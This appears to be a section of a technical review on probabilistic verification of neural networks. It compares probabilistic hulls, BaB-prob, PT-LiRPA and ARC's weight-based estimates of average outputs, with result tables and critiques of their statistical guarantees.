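In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use samples to decide where to cut a region, and proofs for everything else. Their "probabilistic hulls" are boxes whose probability is easy to compute when the inputs carry bell-curve noise. As in the branch and bound of Boetius and colleagues, the boxes proven to fail and those proven safe give a lower and an upper bound on the failure share. The search for boxes works as follows:

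1. The program starts with one large box that contains more than 99.999% of the input probability.
2. It takes the most probable undecided box and runs the network on random points from it.
3. If some of these points fail and others pass, it draws more points and keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the line between safe and unsafe.
4. It fits a regression tree to the points. The tree cuts the box along one input at a time, so that the outputs within each smaller box are similar.
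5. CROWN, a bound-propagation method, tries to prove each smaller box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The program returns the remaining boxes to the undecided list and repeats the process from step 2.

An unlucky sample leads to badly placed cuts and a longer run, but the bound still holds. The result is therefore as sound as CROWN, barring rounding and coding errors.

Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks on one safety property. They compared their method with ProbStar, an earlier tool that tracks sets of inputs through the network and handles only ReLUs. The table gives the proven range of the failure share for four of the networks.

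| Network | Li and colleagues | Time | ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1,6 | 0–1.5% | 47 s | 0.3–6.6% | 316 s |
| N2,2 | 0.8–7.6% | 241 s | 2.0–10.7% | 430 s |
| N3,1 | 2.8–7.7% | 190 s | 3.1–8.6% | 274 s |
| N5,3 | 0–2.7% | 81 s | 0–4.6% | 145 s |

The new method gave the narrower range on all nine networks, but ProbStar proved more failures on eight of them, which made its lower limits higher. Both ranges are valid, so an analyst can combine them. For N1,6, this means the failure share must lie between 0.3% and 1.5%.

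The table compares times on a graphics card with times on ordinary processor cores. Without parallel computing, the new method was 2.3 to 23 times as fast as ProbStar. The factor of 23 is for N1,6, the network on which the team had tried 250 combinations of settings to find the best. On the other eight networks, the method was at most 8.2 times as fast.

A basic branch-and-bound program, which always halves the longest side of a box, reached the two-hour limit on all nine networks. The paper gives no bounds for these runs, although such a program has valid bounds whenever it stops. It gives bounds for a second set of nine networks, which use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLUs. On these, the new method finished within 23 minutes and left 1.4% to 7.8% of the probability undecided. The basic program used the full 30 minutes on seven networks and left 1.6% to 23.2% undecided.

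The tests went up to nine inputs, in networks with 100 ReLUs that steer a landing rocket. The method took 13 to 34 seconds on the four problems tested and left between 8% and 65% of the probability undecided, compared with 36% to 83% for ProbStar. Li and colleagues set both tools to ignore pieces with a probability below 0.1%, so a longer run could narrow the ranges. They acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow out of control as inputs are added.

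They do not sample the undecided boxes, although this would put the 2019 proposal into practice. For N1,6, 10,000 samples from the undecided 1.5% would give the failure share to within 0.025 percentage points with 99% confidence, compared with 1.6 points for the same number from the whole input distribution. For the rocket problem, where 65% is undecided, sampling only the undecided boxes would reduce the error by only a third. The proven range would remain valid even if the narrower estimate were wrong.

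### Samples that estimate probabilities inside the algorithm

BaB-prob, the method of Wang and Tsiotras that splits on ReLUs, starts from a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a correct answer in the whole region. The user states a required probability, and the program proceeds in three steps:

1. If the lower bound reaches the required probability, the network passes. If the upper bound is below it, the network fails.
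2. Otherwise, the program takes the piece with the widest gap between its bounds and splits one undecided ReLU into its active and inactive cases.
3. It computes new linear limits on the margin for both cases, adds up the bounds over all pieces, and returns to step 1.

The soundness proof assumes exact probabilities, but calculating them takes too long with many inputs. In their experiments, Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples, which makes the published verdicts statistical.

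By the paper's formula, an estimated bound about 1.4 percentage points above the required probability is always enough for 99.99% confidence. The program reached this confidence in over 99.5% of the problems it solved. But it checks for success after every split and stops the first time it succeeds. Each check has its own chance of error, so with 1,000 checks the guaranteed limit on the overall chance of error would rise from 0.01% to 10%.

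Each method had 120 seconds per problem to determine whether a network withstands Gaussian noise with a probability of at least 95%. PROVEN, the fastest of the earlier tools, computes linear bounds once and never splits the problem into smaller ones. The table gives the share of problems each method settled, and the BaB-prob figures are from the better of two versions.

| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | Boetius and colleagues | BaB-prob | Average time, BaB-prob |
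|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 65 s |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% | 7 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% | 85 s |
| CIFAR-100 competition networks | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% | 57 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 64 s |

Splitting on inputs worked better on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and splitting on ReLUs worked better on images. On fully connected networks, it was best to split all of one layer's ReLUs before splitting the next layer's, because the limits on the next layer's ReLU inputs are then exact. On convolutional networks, a rule for ordering the splits, borrowed from binary verification, reduced their number by a factor of up to a hundred.

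The noise in these tests was very weak. For the MNIST networks, its standard deviation was about a sixth of the step between neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary image file, assuming the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1. Each test also covered only one wrong class, chosen at random.

The experiments did not compare BaB-prob with plain sampling on these networks. If 185 sampled runs produce no failures, we can be 99.99% confident that the failure share is at most 5%, whatever the network's size. Wang and Tsiotras used SAVER, the sampling toolbox, to supply the correct answers for their smallest test networks. As long as BaB-prob estimates its internal probabilities from samples, its verdict is no more certain than one from sampling the network directly. It would offer more certainty if it computed those probabilities numerically, with a proven limit on the error.

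### Samples in place of proven limits

The straight-line limits used in bound propagation require a lowest and a highest value, l and u, for the input z of each ReLU. In deep networks, the proven values are often far too wide. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, replace them with values observed in random samples. Their method, PT-LiRPA, has three steps:

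1. For each ReLU, it draws random points from the perturbation region and records the smallest and largest z.
2. It uses these two values as l and u in the usual straight-line limits.
3. It propagates the lines through the network and reports robustness if the lower limit on the margin is positive.

The paper's example is a network with two inputs and four ReLUs whose lowest possible output is −33. CROWN proves a lower bound of −42, and PT-LiRPA with 10,000 samples gives −34.4, which is much tighter and still correct.

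The limit can also be wrong, because the observed range of z can be narrower than the true range. At radius 0.755, x1 + x2 in network B reaches 1.51, and the network fails in a tiny corner of the region. PT-LiRPA labels the region robust if the largest sampled sum is below about 1.49. With 10,000 samples, it makes this mistake 42% of the time.

The basic guarantee allows such errors. It promises, with confidence ψ, that the final limit holds for at least a share R of the region, and the failing corner of network B fills only 0.002% of it. The guarantee also requires many samples. For a network with m ReLUs, each ReLU needs its own sample of size

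n ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m).

With R = 99.9% and ψ = 99%, this comes to about 24,000 samples per ReLU for the network in the example, more than twice the number the paper used. An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs would need 3.1 million samples per ReLU. Sampling the network's answers directly would give the same assurance, a failure rate of at most 0.1% with 99% confidence, after 4,600 samples in total if none of them failed.

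A second version of PT-LiRPA aims to cover every point in the region. It extrapolates beyond the samples with extreme value theory, as CLEVER does for slopes, and widens the observed range at the lower end by

(Y2 − Y1) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1).

Y1 and Y2 are the two smallest values in the sample, p is the permitted probability of error, and a describes how quickly the values thin out towards the minimum. A similar correction applies to the upper end. The theory requires a regular pattern near the extremes and holds only in the limit of very large samples. Marzari and colleagues say that for ReLU networks, the program must first split the ReLUs into cases.

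The printed formula also appears to contain a mistake. The exponent should be −1/a for the distribution the paper assumes. In network B, a is 2 for the sum x1 + x2, so when the printed formula is used with a claimed confidence of 99%, the actual confidence is 96%, and the gap grows quickly with a.

Marzari and colleagues report that PT-LiRPA certifies radii up to 3.31 times as large as those from PROVEN, up to 2.26 times as large as those from randomized smoothing, and up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case verifiers. The tests used MNIST and CIFAR networks and a confidence of at least 99%. The method also gave answers to competition problems that formal verifiers had left open. The radii are larger partly because the claim is weaker, since a worst-case verifier must rule out every error and smoothing certifies a different classifier. Marzari and colleagues present their method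 as a supplement to formal proofs for cases that are too hard to prove, not a replacement.

Another method by Marzari and others, ε-ProVe (2024), lists the safe parts of an input region, again with probabilistic guarantees. Wang and Tsiotras group it with methods that split inputs.

### Estimates from the weights alone

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center are trying to match sampling without drawing samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, they calculate a network's average output from its weights. A failure share is also an average, so the same approach can estimate it.

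If the input to a single ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s, one formula gives the average output, which is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. Suppose both inputs of network B carry independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their sum then has a standard deviation of 0.42, so the average margin is 1.5 − 0.17 = 1.33. The failure share is the probability that the sum reaches 1.5, which is 0.02%.

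After a layer of ReLUs, the values no longer follow a bell curve. The researchers therefore describe them by their cumulants, a series of numbers that capture the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones measure how much the values vary, singly and in pairs. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The calculation has four steps:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the input distribution.
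2. At each weighted sum, it updates the cumulants by an exact rule.
3. At each layer of ReLUs, it approximates the new cumulants up to a chosen order K.
4. After the last layer, it returns the estimated average.

The paper proves that, for networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, this approach can reach a given accuracy with about n times less computation than sampling, where n is the number of units per layer. The theorem applies to sufficiently wide networks and small target errors, and it assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs.

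The experiments used random ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and up to 256 units per layer. At 256 units per layer, the best versions used as many arithmetic operations as sampling, but their squared error was about 1,000 times smaller on networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller on networks with four. On networks with eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The comparison counts operations rather than seconds, and in the current code, minor steps outside the main calculation take up most of the running time.

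The advantage was largest for rare events. On networks with four hidden layers, one version used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million, where that many samples would give a worse estimate than guessing zero. It beat the other methods tested for probabilities down to nearly two in 100 million.

The theorem limits the average error over many random networks, so the estimate for a given classifier is neither a proof nor a statistical guarantee. The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this was because training makes the weights less random. For trained networks, and for networks designed to mislead the method, they expect to need information about how the weights were produced.

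They conjecture that, given such information, reasoning from a network's structure can match any other way of estimating its behaviour, though they call this conjecture bold. If it is true, researchers could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

### Many inputs and rare failures

Neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and Tsiotras tested a full-size ImageNet classifier or a language model. Wang and Tsiotras left out some of the competition's networks because they did not fit in the graphics card's memory. PROVERO, which only samples, had run on ImageNet classifiers several years earlier. The bounds proved without any sampling are for problems with at most nine inputs, and the BaB-prob results for images depend on sampled probabilities.

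The thousandfold reduction in samples from a partial proof would be most useful for rare failures, but these experiments did not reach that range. The tests of BaB-prob allowed a failure share of 5%. The smallest undecided share that Li and colleagues report is 1.35%. At that share, samples from the undecided boxes would be 74 times as effective as samples from the whole distribution.
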